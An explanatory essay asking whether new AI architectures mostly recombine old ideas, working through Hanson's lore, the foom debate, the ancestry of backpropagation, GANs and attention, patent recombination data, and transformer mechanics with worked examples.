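# Are new AI architectures mostly rearrangements of old ideas, and what would that mean for the pace of AI progress?

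## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

In a July 2011 blog post, *Debating Yudkowsky*, the economist Robin Hanson wrote that, according to the lore of older researchers in artificial intelligence (AI), a newly proposed architecture is "almost always some sort of rearranging of older architectural concepts". An architecture is roughly the design of an AI system's parts and how they connect, as distinct from what the system knows. Hanson gave this lore as one of five reasons to doubt that a single discovery about design could put one AI project far ahead of all the others.

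In *AI Progress Estimate*, a post he began in 2012, Hanson says he was an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, first at Lockheed and then at NASA's Ames centre. His George Mason University faculty biography, *Robin D. Hanson*, also lists this work, along with a doctorate in social science and master's degrees in physics and philosophy. So he was passing on what he took to be common opinion among people he had worked with. He offered no data to support it, such as a survey or a list of architectures and the earlier ideas behind them, and he named no researchers.

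The remark came out of a long argument with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In 2008, on the blog they shared, the two debated whether an AI able to improve its own design might go very quickly from modest ability to overwhelming power, an event nicknamed "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints those posts with a transcript of their in-person debate in June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. The motion was that the first movers in an "intelligence explosion" would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first farmers or industrialists had of theirs. Yudkowsky argued for it. He imagined a small team combining published work with a few deep insights of its own, and he guessed that the field still lacked about ten insights as big as Judea Pearl's work on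 causality. Hanson thought the scenario possible but improbable. The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 after it. Hanson gave the result little weight because, in his experience, contrarians usually win such debates.

Hanson had put the lore more loosely on stage, saying that old hands hear of a new model and remember a similar earlier one with a different name. This covers two different complaints. Relabelling brings back an old design under a new name and adds nothing. Recombination joins existing parts in a way nobody had tried, and the result may do something no earlier system could. Hanson allowed for that possibility in the same answer, saying "maybe we'll find the right combination", though he expected it to have a lot of pieces.

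Lore of this kind has some value as evidence, because people with decades in a field know its abandoned projects and newcomers often do not. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview, Hanson similarly called long-serving researchers the best source on how far AI still had to go, because they had met more of the problems and techniques. But resemblances are easy to find in hindsight, and the people who stay in a field for decades are a selected group. Yudkowsky remarked at Jane Street that senior people in AI had often reached their rank by "having failed to build it for the longest period of time", though he allowed for exceptions.

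Hanson later questioned veterans, and between 2012 and 2017 he recorded answers from fourteen named specialists. He asked how far their own subfield had come towards human ability in twenty years, not whether its ideas were old. The same post also includes a near exception to the lore, Pearl's 1988 book on probabilistic reasoning. Hanson describes it as such a big advance that progress over thirty years looks like a slowdown after it. Yudkowsky had picked the same book as his example of a real insight.

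The lore is more useful than the evidence for it suggests, because Hanson wrote six years before the transformer, the architecture behind most of today's language models. Nobody could have fitted the lore to the designs that followed, so it can be tested against them.

Testing the claim requires a more precise definition of architecture than Hanson's. At Jane Street, he contrasted architecture with content, meaning the facts, routines and strategies that fill a mind. He compared a mind to New York, which thrives because so many people do so many particular things there, and predicted that a better-planned city in the desert would attract few of them. Later in the exchange, he granted that Yudkowsky might call much of this content "architecture", and added that "if it's a million little pieces, architecture is kind of—content". Under that usage, small improvements in design don't count as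 architecture, so the claim that architecture adds little is true partly by definition.

Sorting by origin separates architecture from content more cleanly than sorting by size. Architecture is the design of a model that is fixed before any training, including which computations it performs and how they are connected. Small changes to that design are still changes of architecture, however many there are. Content is the knowledge in the system, whether people wrote it in by hand or the system learned it from data.

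### Networks, training and cost

Nearly all the systems at issue are neural networks. A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another through a long series of simple sums, arranged in stages, or layers. Each unit in a layer takes the numbers x from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight w, adds up the products and a constant b, and passes the total through a simple function f:

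output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A common choice for f replaces every negative total with zero. Some nonlinear step like this is necessary because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum, so without it a hundred layers could do no more than one. The weights start out as random numbers, so the output is noise at first.

Training is the search for weights that reduce the loss, a score for the model's error. A language model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. Its loss is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that did come next. The loss is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 4.6 when p is 0.01. A procedure called backpropagation then works out, for every weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss. The training program shifts each weight slightly in the direction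 that lowers the loss, then moves on to the next batch of text.

Researchers count the cost of all this in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal places. To pass one token through a standard network takes about two FLOP per weight, a multiplication and an addition, and to work out the corrections takes about four more. For a network of N weights trained on D tokens the total is therefore roughly

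C ≈ 6 × N × D

The usual word for this total is compute. It covers the arithmetic spent on running a finished model as well as on training it.

### What counts as architecture

GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI presented in 2020, shows how architecture differs from the other things that go into a model.

| Ingredient | What it decides | In GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Which computations the model performs and how they connect | A transformer with 96 layers and 175 billion weights |
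| Training objective | What counts as an error | Predict the next token |
| Optimizer | How far each weight moves at each step | Adam, a method from 2014 that adapts the step for each weight |
| Data | Which examples the model trains on | About 300 billion tokens, mostly from web pages and books |
| Compute | How much arithmetic goes into training | About 3 × 10²³ FLOP |

The formula gives the compute figure as 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3.15 × 10²³. The number of weights is part of the architecture because the designers chose it in advance. Training then set the values of the weights, which are not part of the architecture and which held whatever GPT-3 had learned about geography or grammar.

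Replacing a transformer with an LSTM while keeping the same objective, optimizer and data would be a change of architecture. A transformer relates all positions in a text to one another through attention, a weighted average of stored items that gives the most weight to those that best match a query. An LSTM, a type of network introduced in 1997, reads a text one token at a time and uses gates to control what its memory keeps.

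Several of the best-known advances since GPT-3 did not come from new architectures. In 2022 OpenAI took models of the GPT-3 design and trained them further on answers that people had written or ranked, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. This changed the training objective and the data. Human raters preferred the answers of a retrained model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original with 175 billion, and ChatGPT grew out of this work. Also in 2022, DeepMind trained Chinchilla with about the same compute as its earlier model Gopher and a nearly identical design, but with a quarter of the weights and more than four times the text, and Chinchilla performed better. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1, released in January 2025, from a language model it already had. It kept the network's design and rewarded the model for correct answers in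 mathematics and programming until the model regularly wrote out long chains of reasoning.

These cases show how much can change while the architecture stays the same. They don't refute Hanson's veterans, who were talking about architectures. The cases count as algorithmic progress, a broader term that covers every improvement other than more compute, whether in architecture, training method, optimizer or choice of data.

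Freethink's more recent *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets* goes further than the lore, and credits all four big breakthroughs in large language models to new sources of data. Its title is a claim about whether the ideas are new, but its argument is about what caused the improvement. Someone could accept either and reject the other.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Arguments about old ideas in AI tend to conflate three questions. Are the parts of new architectures old? How much does architecture contribute to a system's performance, compared with compute, data and other factors? Will progress be slow, or smooth? A historian can answer the first by breaking a design into parts and dating each one. Answering the second takes experiments in which researchers swap one component, hold everything else equal and measure the difference. Answering the third also requires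 knowing how quickly compute and data are growing, and how often useful changes turn up.

The age of an architecture's components tells us little about how large an advance it is. Suppose a team combines two components that the field has known for twenty years. The improvement can be measured by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which compute would have to rise to match the improvement without adopting the new architecture. A rival could match a gain of 1.05 with 5 per cent more compute, but matching a gain of 100 would take 100 times as much, which most rivals could not afford.

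Pace is also an open question, because a field whose components are all old could progress quickly or slowly, and smoothly or in jumps. Suppose one field finds a recombination worth 5 per cent every month. After five years the gains have multiplied to 1.05⁶⁰, or about 19. Suppose a second field finds nothing for almost five years and then finds one recombination worth a factor of 19. Both have made the same total progress, but the team that made the second field's jump would for a while have a lead that nobody gets from a 5 per cent gain. Economists and forecasters use "lumpiness" for the degree to which progress comes in a few large steps rather than many small ones. Lumpiness is different from speed. A third field that finds one 5 per cent gain a year also progresses smoothly, but after five years it has improved only by a factor of 1.28.

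Writers have disagreed about what this implies for the pace of AI progress. Hanson told AI Impacts in 2019 that innovation consists mostly of many small steps, and he put human-level AI at least a century away. Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms* is more hopeful. It suggests that the necessary algorithms might already exist, and that with the right training datasets, breakthroughs might come ten times faster than through algorithmic advances alone.

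It also doesn't follow that an architecture made from old parts will have only small effects. Econlib's *learning the bitter lesson in 2026* holds that gains in performance follow scale more reliably than "architectural cleverness". Its example is computer vision, where convolutional networks, which learn visual patterns from data, replaced programmers' hand-made detectors for edges and shapes once engineers could train such networks at scale. The example only partly supports the claim, because scale was necessary but the new system also had a different design from the one it replaced.

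Hanson had other grounds for his conclusion besides the lore. In *Debating Yudkowsky* he also argued that new architecture deserved only small credit for recent successes, which he attributed to cheaper hardware and the integration of many small contributions. He based his expectation of small steps on research on innovation in general, and also cited the lesson Douglas Lenat, an AI researcher, drew from his program Eurisko, that knowledge matters more than design. He needed these further arguments because even if every part of every architecture were decades old, one team could still pull far ahead by being first to find the arrangement that works.

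## How to tell a new idea from a rearranged one

Whether the parts of an architecture are old depends on how closely an earlier idea must resemble them to count as an ancestor. Someone who objects that a new method "was done in 1990" may mean that the equations are the same, or only that someone had a similar idea. Most cases fall into one of four grades of ancestry.

| Grade | What someone has to show | Example |
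|---|---|---|
| Mathematically identical | The two methods are the same equations under different names | The gradient calculation in Seppo Linnainmaa's 1970 thesis and the backpropagation of the 1980s |
| Special case or generalisation | Fixing or freeing some part of one method gives the other | Linear regression, from the early 1800s, is a network with one layer and no nonlinear step |
| Same purpose, different mechanism | Both do the same job by different computations | Averaging neighbouring units, or keeping only the largest, makes a vision network less sensitive to small shifts |
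| Shared inspiration only | Both start from the same observation, but neither yields the other | Alexander Bain's linked nerve cells of 1873 and today's networks both start from the brain |

Algebra can settle a claim that two methods are identical, or that one is a special case of the other. Sometimes the algebra is hard, and then finding the link is a discovery in its own right. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that a connection strengthens when the cells at both ends are active together. In symbols, Δwᵢ = η xᵢ y, for a weight w, an input x, an output y and a small step size η. Under this rule the weights can grow without limit. Wang and Raj (2017), in *On the Origin of Deep Learning*, recount how Erkki Oja cured this in 1982 by rescaling the weights after every step, which for small η gives

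Δwᵢ = η y (xᵢ − y wᵢ)

Oja then showed that a unit following this rule carries out principal component analysis, which statisticians already used to find the direction in which data vary most. So a rule that began as a guess about nerve cells led to an existing statistical technique without anyone copying it.

### Convolution and backpropagation

A convolutional network slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across an image and applies the same weights at every position. A filter that responds to a vertical edge therefore finds that edge anywhere. Sharing weights also means the layer needs far fewer of them. A 5 × 5 filter has 25 weights and produces 576 outputs from an image of 28 × 28 pixels. If each output had its own connection to every pixel, the layer would need about 450,000 weights.

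The Japanese engineer Kunihiko Fukushima built a network on this plan, the Neocognitron, in 1979. He based it on studies of the cat's visual cortex, where some cells respond to edges at particular angles and others tolerate small shifts. Schmidhuber (2014), in *Deep Learning in Neural Networks*, a survey by a co-inventor of the LSTM, calls the Neocognitron very similar to the prize-winning vision networks of the 2010s, with their alternating layers of filters and downsampling. But Fukushima trained his network differently. He set the weights by hand or by a local rule under which units competed to respond, without using correct answers. Yann LeCun and colleagues applied backpropagation to layers of Fukushima's type in 1989. Schmidhuber (2013), in *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013*, describes the best image networks of 2013 as combinations of "two ancient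 concepts", backpropagation and Neocognitron-like layers, plus some later tricks. One such network, from his own group, had made half as many errors as people in a 2011 traffic sign contest.

LeCun's network has nearly the same architecture as its ancestor, so the lore that Hanson reported is right about this case. But the main change in 1989 was in the training method, which the lore doesn't cover. A veteran who remarked only that the layers were old would have missed that change.

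Backpropagation has a longer and more contested ancestry. It is a training method and not an architecture, but people argue about its origins in the same way. It rests on the chain rule of calculus. If a weight w affects a unit a, a affects a later unit b, and b affects the loss E, then

dE/dw = dE/db × db/da × da/dw

Backpropagation starts at the loss and works backwards, so it computes dE/db once and reuses it for every weight that affects the loss through b. A cruder method is to change one weight slightly, rerun the network to see how the loss changes, and repeat this for every other weight. For GPT-3, that would take 175 billion runs for a single round of corrections, whereas backpropagation needs about as much computation as three runs.

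Engineers were already using the chain rule in this way around 1960 to tune control systems with several stages. Schmidhuber credits Linnainmaa, then a master's student, with the first explicit and efficient version for arbitrary networks of calculations. Linnainmaa supplied working FORTRAN code but did not mention neural networks. Paul Werbos discussed applying the method to neural networks in 1974 and, according to Schmidhuber, published the first efficient application to them in 1981. David Rumelhart and colleagues popularized the method in 1986 with experiments in which a network's inner layers developed useful representations.

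Wang and Raj's table of milestones lists Werbos and 1974 for backpropagation and leaves out Linnainmaa. Schmidhuber dates the idea by its mathematics, and Wang and Raj by its arrival in neural networks, but they don't disagree about any equation. Someone who cares most about when it was shown to be worth using could defend 1986 just as well.

### The dispute over adversarial networks

The quarrel over generative adversarial networks (GANs) is harder to settle, because the parties disagree about the mathematics too. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, trained two networks against each other. A generator G turns random numbers z into an image, for example. A discriminator D looks at an image and estimates the probability that it came from the real data and not from G. Training adjusts D to raise the following quantity and G to lower it:

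V = average of log D(x) over real images x + average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over random z

Goodfellow and colleagues proved that if the two networks could represent any function, the game would have a single solution. The generator's images would follow the same distribution as the real ones, the discriminator could do no better than output ½ for every image, and V would be 2 log ½, or about −1.39.

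Schmidhuber holds that he published the principle behind generative adversarial networks (GANs) in 1990. In his "artificial curiosity", one network produces outputs and another predicts their effects, and the first learns to produce outputs whose effects the second gets wrong. Schmidhuber (2019) derives a GAN from this by defining the effect of an output as 1 if it belongs to a given set and 0 if it doesn't. The predictor then does the discriminator's job, and a generator trained to maximise the predictor's error learns to produce fakes that the predictor classifies as real. This makes the GAN look like a special case of artificial curiosity, except that a GAN's discriminator also trains on real images, which no generator produced. Nearly all the generator's own images have the effect 0, so a predictor trained only on those would learn to output 0 for every image.

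Schmidhuber names a second related method from the early 1990s, predictability minimization. One network encodes data as several numbers, and an opposing predictor learns to predict each number from the others. The first network learns to make those predictions fail, which pushes the numbers towards statistical independence.

This comparison came up before the GAN paper was published. NIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted it, put the anonymous reviews online. One referee called the idea "interesting and seemingly novel". Another noted that predictability minimization (PM) turns data into independent numbers while a GAN does the reverse, and asked whether the GAN should be called "inverse PM". The authors replied that PM only regularises a network's inner units, that its two networks have separate objectives, and that a GAN is a minimax game, in which the two networks push one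 quantity in opposite directions. They gave little weight to the fact that both methods use competition, since "nearly all forms of engineering" involve it.

Schmidhuber disputes the point about the game, saying that the guesser minimises exactly the function its opponent maximises. The distinction is also less clear in practice. Early in training the discriminator rejects fakes with near certainty, so log(1 − D(G(z))) hardly changes and the generator learns little. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggested having the generator maximise log D(G(z)) instead. With that change, the two networks no longer optimise the same function in opposite directions.

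The referee's point about direction seems more important. A network that turns photographs into codes can't by itself produce a photograph, and Schmidhuber concedes that no paper on predictability minimization explicitly mentioned using the method as a generative model. Predictability minimization doesn't fit neatly into any of the four grades, because it has a similar mechanism but a different purpose.

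Goodfellow and colleagues cited another relative, noise-contrastive estimation, in which a model learns by telling real data from random noise. The noise never changes, so learning slows once the model is roughly right about even a few of the variables. The GAN replaces the fixed noise with an opponent that keeps improving.

### Why ancestors are easy to find

People who look for an idea's ancestors usually start with an idea that succeeded. Schmidhuber compiled his survey of 888 references by starting from recent results and tracing their ideas back through half a century, sometimes by following citations of citations. He warns that he may have missed important work and that his familiarity with his own group's research surely biased the survey. He is also a party to several of the disputes it covers. But even a neutral historian who worked backwards would find an ancestor for anything that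 worked, if they searched widely enough. Hanson's veterans also searched backwards, relying on memory.

Wang and Raj's table starts with Aristotle, around 300 BC. He held that things close together in space or time become associated in the mind, and Wang and Raj see the same assumption in programs that sort nearby data points into groups. The ideas are similar, but nobody could have written such a program from reading Aristotle.

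Finding an ancestor for a design does little to show that the design is a rearrangement of old ideas. Suppose a determined historian could find an ancestor for 98 per cent of recombinations and for 90 per cent of designs that contain a new idea. Finding one would then favour recombination by only 98 to 90.

Histories that start from today's systems have no reason to mention old ideas that led nowhere. For example, the first model neuron, which Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described in 1943, had inhibitory inputs, any one of which could stop it from firing. Wang and Raj call this unconventional even today and think it might deserve another look. Suppose researchers publish 1,000 ideas in a year and 10 of them end up in successful systems. A historian looking back finds an old idea in every success, but researchers at the time had to pick those 10 from the 1,000 without knowing which would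 work, and that was most of the work.

Under a stricter test, an older paper counts as an ancestor of a newer system only if a competent reader of the paper, using the standard methods of the newer system's day, could have built that system without a further discovery. Aristotle's work clearly fails this test. The Neocognitron comes close to passing, because backpropagation was well known by 1989, so a reader of Fukushima had most of what LeCun used and only had to see that backpropagation and Fukushima's design fit together. In 1979, the same reader would probably not have known how to train the network.

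Linnainmaa's thesis contains all the mathematics of backpropagation, but it would not have helped with the artificial neurons of the 1950s and 1960s, which switched from off to on at a threshold. The slope of such a step is zero everywhere except at the jump, so backpropagation has nothing to pass back, and researchers first had to replace the step with a smooth curve. Even then, a reader who could build the system could not tell from the equations whether its inner layers would learn anything useful, and researchers had to find out by experiment.

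To get from artificial curiosity to the GAN, a reader would have to choose membership of a data set as the effect to predict, let the predictor see real examples, and deal with the stalled generator. None of these steps looks large. In Le Random's interview *Ian Goodfellow on Inventing GANs*, Goodfellow agrees that the story began about two weeks before the conference deadline, which suggests that he already had the parts he needed. But two decades passed before anyone took those steps. They may have been less obvious than they look now, or not worth trying on the computers of the 1990s.

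### How common recombination is outside AI

American patent law requires an invention to be non-obvious as well as new, which is close to the stricter test. Patents also offer a base rate for how often inventions combine older things. If nearly every invention does, Hanson's lore is true of AI but equally true of other fields.

The economist W. Brian Arthur has argued that people assemble new technologies from existing components, and that each new technology can become a component of later ones. He makes this argument at greatest length in *The Nature of Technology* (2009). In an earlier article with Wolfgang Polak, he wrote that "new technologies are never created from nothing". Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues measured this process in *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (2014), using US patent records from 1790 to 2010.

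They used the codes that patent examiners attach to each patent to describe the technologies responsible for its novelty. There are about 161,000 codes in 474 classes. One code, for example, stands for the use of superconductors above 30 kelvin in measuring and testing. If an earlier patent carries codes A and B, a later patent with only A and B reuses that combination. A patent with A, B and C adds a new combination, even if all three codes are old. A patent adds a new component only if it carries a code never seen before.

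Of all the patents, 77 per cent carried at least two codes. Single-code patents fell from nearly half of the total in the nineteenth century to about 12 per cent now. About 60 of every 100 new patents introduced a new combination of codes, and the other 40 refined an existing one. Youn and colleagues found that this ratio held for almost two centuries. New codes, by contrast, became rare after about 1870. Some 150,000 had appeared by the end of the nineteenth century, and the more than seven million patents that followed added only about 11,000, so well under 1 per cent of those patents can have introduced a new component.

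That last figure overstates the case because when the Patent Office creates a code, examiners go back and apply it to every earlier patent that fits. A technology that nobody recognised as distinct until 1980 can therefore end up with a nineteenth-century date. The result also depends on how finely the examiners divide technology, since a broad code can hide a lot of novelty. Still, the figures would have to be wrong by a very large factor for new components to be common.

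The codes are a weak guide to an invention's importance. Youn and colleagues give the example of the patent on recombinant DNA, the technique for joining genetic material from different sources. It has 24 codes, 20 of them from the same class, so judged by its codes it looks like a rearrangement of closely related technologies. They also describe the laser as a combination of highly reflective cavities, pure materials that amplify light and a supply of light at specific wavelengths. Lasers and recombinant DNA are two more reasons not to assume that an invention built from old parts is a small advance.

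Inventors are also unlikely to run out of arrangements. 161,000 codes can form about 13 billion pairs and about 700 trillion sets of three. The economist Martin Weitzman based a 1998 model on this kind of growth. Most of these combinations are useless, such as the espresso-making toothbrush that Youn and colleagues mention.

### Attempts to score novelty

Patent codes work fairly well as a measure because examiners must apply them to every patent, but AI architectures have no such system. Hanson suggests a substitute in *AI Architecture*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias from the era of large language models. He also grants that gains in architecture have plausibly made "a substantial contribution to performance gains", which is more than he allowed in 2011.

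Hanson proposes defining an uninformed Bayesian prior over all possible AI architectures, then tracking the probability it gives to each new system as it appears. Such a prior assigns a probability to every design without reference to the ones people have built. Hanson doesn't say how to construct it. One way would be to fix a simple language for describing designs and halve the probability for each extra bit a description needs, so a design with an L-bit description gets 2⁻ᴸ. Hanson hopes the resulting data would help forecast how fast and how unevenly architectures improve.

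A score of this kind would measure how complicated a design is, not how old its parts are. Because the prior contains no record of earlier work, a convolutional network would get the same score in 1979, when convolution was new, as in 2013. To detect recombination, the language would have to add a short name for each component once someone had published it. With 1,000 named components, each name takes about 10 bits, so a design that joins five of them takes about 50 bits, plus the bits needed to describe how they connect. A component without a name has to be spelled out operation by operation, which might take hundreds of bits. The historian's difficulty then returns, because someone must decide which old components should get a name and how close a match has to be.

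Hanson also wanted to score parameter settings. A reader objected that almost every weight comes out different each time someone trains a network, so individual values mean nothing. The objection is good if Hanson meant learned weights, but it doesn't apply if he meant the settings that designers choose, such as the size of each training step.

Sternlicht and Hope (2025), in *CHIMERA*, relied on researchers' own descriptions of their work. They trained a language model to find statements in paper abstracts that present the work as a combination of ideas or as inspired by another idea. Two annotators with doctorates first labelled 580 abstracts by hand and found no such statement in 311 of them, even though a keyword search had picked those out as promising. The trained model then extracted 28,164 recombinations from AI abstracts dated 2019 to 2024. About two thirds were blends of concepts,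 and the rest were inspirations, such as a method for robot exploration modelled on the way dogs herd sheep. Just over half of the inspirations crossed from one discipline to another, but fewer than 10 per cent of the blends did.

The extraction is fairly rough. The model scored 0.76 out of 1 at deciding whether an abstract describes a recombination, close to the 0.79 agreement between human annotators. It scored 0.45 at identifying what the recombination consisted of, compared with 0.64 for the humans.

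A larger limitation is that the method detects only the recombinations that authors describe. In their abstract, Goodfellow and colleagues propose "a new framework" and name no older idea that it combines, so an annotator following the rules would probably mark it as containing no recombination. The count therefore can't show what share of AI papers rearrange old ideas, or how much each idea it finds draws on older ones. The method does avoid the historian's habit of starting from successes, because the model also processed papers that came to nothing. Checking which of the 28,000 recombinations other researchers later took up would give an estimate of how often a rearrangement succeeds.

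## Where the parts of the transformer came from

Eight researchers, most of them at Google, published the transformer in June 2017 as a design for machine translation. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier work for most of the transformer's parts, which makes the design a good test of the lore that Hanson reported.

### One token's path through a layer

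Suppose the model receives the sentence "The cat slept because it was tired", with each word as one token. For each token, the program looks up a list of 512 numbers learned for that word in training, then adds to it a second list of 512 numbers that encodes the word's place in the sentence. The sum for "it", x, enters the first of six layers at the same time as the sums for the other six words.

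The first half of the layer is attention. The layer multiplies x by three matrices of learned weights to get three new lists: a query q, a key k and a value v. It then compares the query of "it" with the key of every word in the sentence by a dot product, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Dividing each dot product by √d, where d is the number of entries in a key, gives a score s. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

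weightᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ))

If "cat" has a score of 3, "tired" a score of 1 and the other five words 0, the weights are 0.72 for "cat", 0.10 for "tired" and about 0.04 for each of the others. The output for "it" is the average of the seven values with those weights, so most of it comes from "cat". With the queries, keys and values of all the words stacked as the rows of Q, K and V, the whole calculation is

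Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

The layer runs eight of these calculations, called heads, side by side. Each head uses keys of 64 numbers and has its own matrices, so one head can connect "it" with "cat" while another connects "it" with "tired". The layer joins the eight outputs, mixes them with one more matrix, adds the result to the original x and rescales the sum.

The second half of the layer is the feed-forward block, an ordinary small network that processes each word separately. The layer again adds the block's output to the block's input and rescales the result. The list of 512 numbers for "it" now carries information about the cat and goes on to the next layer.

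### Attention as a weighted average

Statisticians had a formula of this shape in 1964, when Elizbar Nadaraya and Geoffrey Watson separately proposed a way to predict from past examples without assuming any particular curve. Suppose someone knows the sizes x₁, x₂, … and prices y₁, y₂, … of some houses and wants to predict the price of a house of size x. Nadaraya-Watson regression averages all the known prices and gives more weight to houses of similar size:

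prediction = w₁y₁ + … + wₙyₙ, where wᵢ = K(x, xᵢ) / (K(x, x₁) + … + K(x, xₙ))

The kernel K measures similarity. *Survival Analysis as Imprecise Classification with Trainable Kernels* (2025) matches the parts of this calculation to the terms used in attention. In the house example, the new house is the query, the known sizes are the keys and the known prices are the values.

The match is closer with a common kernel, the Gaussian exp(−|q − k|²/2σ²), in which σ controls how fast the weight falls with distance. Since |q − k|² = |q|² − 2q·k + |k|², this kernel is exp(q·k/σ²) multiplied by one factor that depends only on q and another that depends only on k. The q factor cancels when the weights are divided by their total, and the k factor also cancels if all the keys have the same length. The weights are then the softmax of q·k/σ², and setting σ² = √d gives the transformer's attention weights.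 *No Intelligence Without Statistics* (2025) reasonably calls the 1964 method a "proto-attention mechanism".

But Nadaraya-Watson regression measures plain distance between inputs, whereas attention learns what should count as similar, a difference that *Supervised Learning with In-Context Prediction* (2025) stresses. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) describes the transformer as a smoother whose kernel the optimizer tunes to the task. The values being averaged in Nadaraya-Watson regression are observed data, such as house prices, while a transformer computes new values in every layer. Attention therefore generalises the 1964 method, but developing it from that method still required the idea of putting such an average inside a network and training the kernel by backpropagation.

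That idea reached translation in 2014. Neural translation systems at the time used two recurrent networks, an encoder that read the source sentence and a decoder that wrote the translation. The only link between them was a single list of numbers of fixed length, which had to hold the entire sentence, and quality fell as sentences grew longer. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, kept the encoder's state hⱼ at every source word instead. Before each output word, their decoder computed a score for every source word, put the scores through a softmax and took the weighted average of the states:

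c = α₁h₁ + … + αₙhₙ

In tests on English-to-French translation, attention raised BLEU from 17.8 to 26.8 for networks trained on sentences of up to 50 words. BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how far its wording overlaps with a human one. Longer training brought the score to 28.5, while Moses, a conventional system built on tables of phrases, scored 33.3. The network's vocabulary was only 30,000 words per language, and on sentences without unknown words it scored 36.2, slightly above Moses at 35.6. Attention helped most on long sentences. In one about hospital admissions, the system without attention translated "based on his status as a health care worker" into French for "based on his state of health", while the one with attention translated it correctly.

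Bahdanau and colleagues named Alex Graves's 2013 handwriting generator as a forerunner of their work. It also averaged over its input, using Gaussian kernels to set the weights, but the centres of those kernels could only move forward. That suits handwriting but not translation, because word order differs between languages.

The 2017 formula differs from the 2014 one in a few details. Bahdanau and colleagues calculated each score with a small network, v·tanh(Ws + Uh), where s is the decoder's state. Minh-Thang Luong and colleagues were using dot products by 2015, and Vaswani and colleagues describe their own method as identical to dot-product attention except that it divides each score by √d. They added the division because dot products grow with the length of the lists. If the entries of q and k are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, a dot product over 64 entries has a standard deviation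 of 8. When scores are that far apart, the softmax tends to give nearly all the weight to one word. Its slope there is nearly zero, so training stalls. Dividing by √64 brings the standard deviation back to 1. The 2014 system also used the same list hⱼ as both key and value, while the transformer computes them separately.

A third relative comes from physics. In 1982 John Hopfield described a network that stores patterns and, starting from a damaged copy, settles on the stored pattern closest to it. A Hopfield network of d units can hold only about 0.138d random patterns, so about 138 for 1,000 units. From 2016, researchers raised that limit by making the network favour close matches more steeply. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, extended the steepest version from on-off units to continuous numbers. With the stored patterns as the columns of X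 and the current state ξ, their network updates by

new ξ = X softmax(β Xᵀξ)

The Hopfield update becomes transformer attention if we take ξ as the query and X as the keys, set β = 1/√d, and multiply the result by one more matrix to produce the values. Ramsauer and colleagues also proved that a single update usually comes very close to the right pattern if the patterns are well separated. This matters because a Hopfield network normally repeats its update until it settles, while a transformer layer runs once.

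One version of the Hopfield network has the same equations as attention, so the match earns the highest grade of ancestry. But that version was published three years after the transformer, so it can't be where attention came from. Hopfield's original 1982 network had the same purpose but a different mechanism. It stored its memories in one matrix, the sum of x xᵀ over all stored patterns x, and recalled a memory by multiplying that matrix by the current state. The entry in row i and column j of x xᵀ is the product of entries i and j of x.

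### Attention without the softmax

Without the softmax, attention also reduces to a single matrix, and that form has a precursor from 1991. Schmidhuber (1991), in *Learning Temporary Variable Binding with Dynamic Links*, built a system from two networks. The slow network learned in the usual way. At every time step, it used the current input to change the fast network's weights, which served as a short-term memory. *Learning To Control Fast-Weight Memories*, his longer article on the method, presents the pair as an alternative to recurrent networks, since a single weight can hold information that would otherwise need a whole unit.

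In the simplest arrangement, the slow network has one output for each fast weight, which becomes unwieldy as the fast network grows. In Schmidhuber's other arrangement, it has one output for each unit where a connection starts and one for each unit where a connection ends. The weight from unit a to unit b changes by the product of the slow network's outputs for those two units, sₐ × s_b. For a fast network with 100 inputs and 100 outputs, this cuts the slow network's outputs from 10,000 to 200.

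Thirty years later Imanol Schlag, Kazuki Irie and Schmidhuber showed in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (2021) that attention without the softmax works the same way. Suppose the model reads from left to right, and each token may draw only on itself and earlier tokens. Without the softmax and the scaling, the weight on token i is just the dot product kᵢ·q_t, and the output at token t is

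o_t = v₁(k₁·q_t) + v₂(k₂·q_t) + … + v_t(k_t·q_t)

Each term vᵢ(kᵢ·q_t) equals (vᵢkᵢᵀ)q_t, where vᵢkᵢᵀ is a matrix. Every term contains the same q_t, so it can be taken outside the sum:

o_t = (v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … + v_tk_tᵀ) q_t = W_t q_t

The matrix in brackets grows by one term with every token, so the model can update it as it reads:

W_t = W_(t−1) + v_t k_tᵀ

This is Schmidhuber's product rule. The key holds the outputs for the units where connections start, and the value holds the outputs for the units where they end.

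Two tokens are enough to check it. The first has key (1, 0) and value (2, 1), and the second has key (0, 1) and value (0, 3). Below, a semicolon separates the rows of a matrix.

- After the first token, W₁ = v₁k₁ᵀ = [2 0; 1 0].
- The second token adds v₂k₂ᵀ = [0 0; 0 3], so W₂ = [2 0; 1 3].
- With the query (3, 1), the memory returns W₂q = (2×3 + 0×1, 1×3 + 3×1) = (6, 6).

The direct calculation gives the same result. The dot products of the query with the two keys are 3 and 1, and 3×(2, 1) + 1×(0, 3) = (6, 6).

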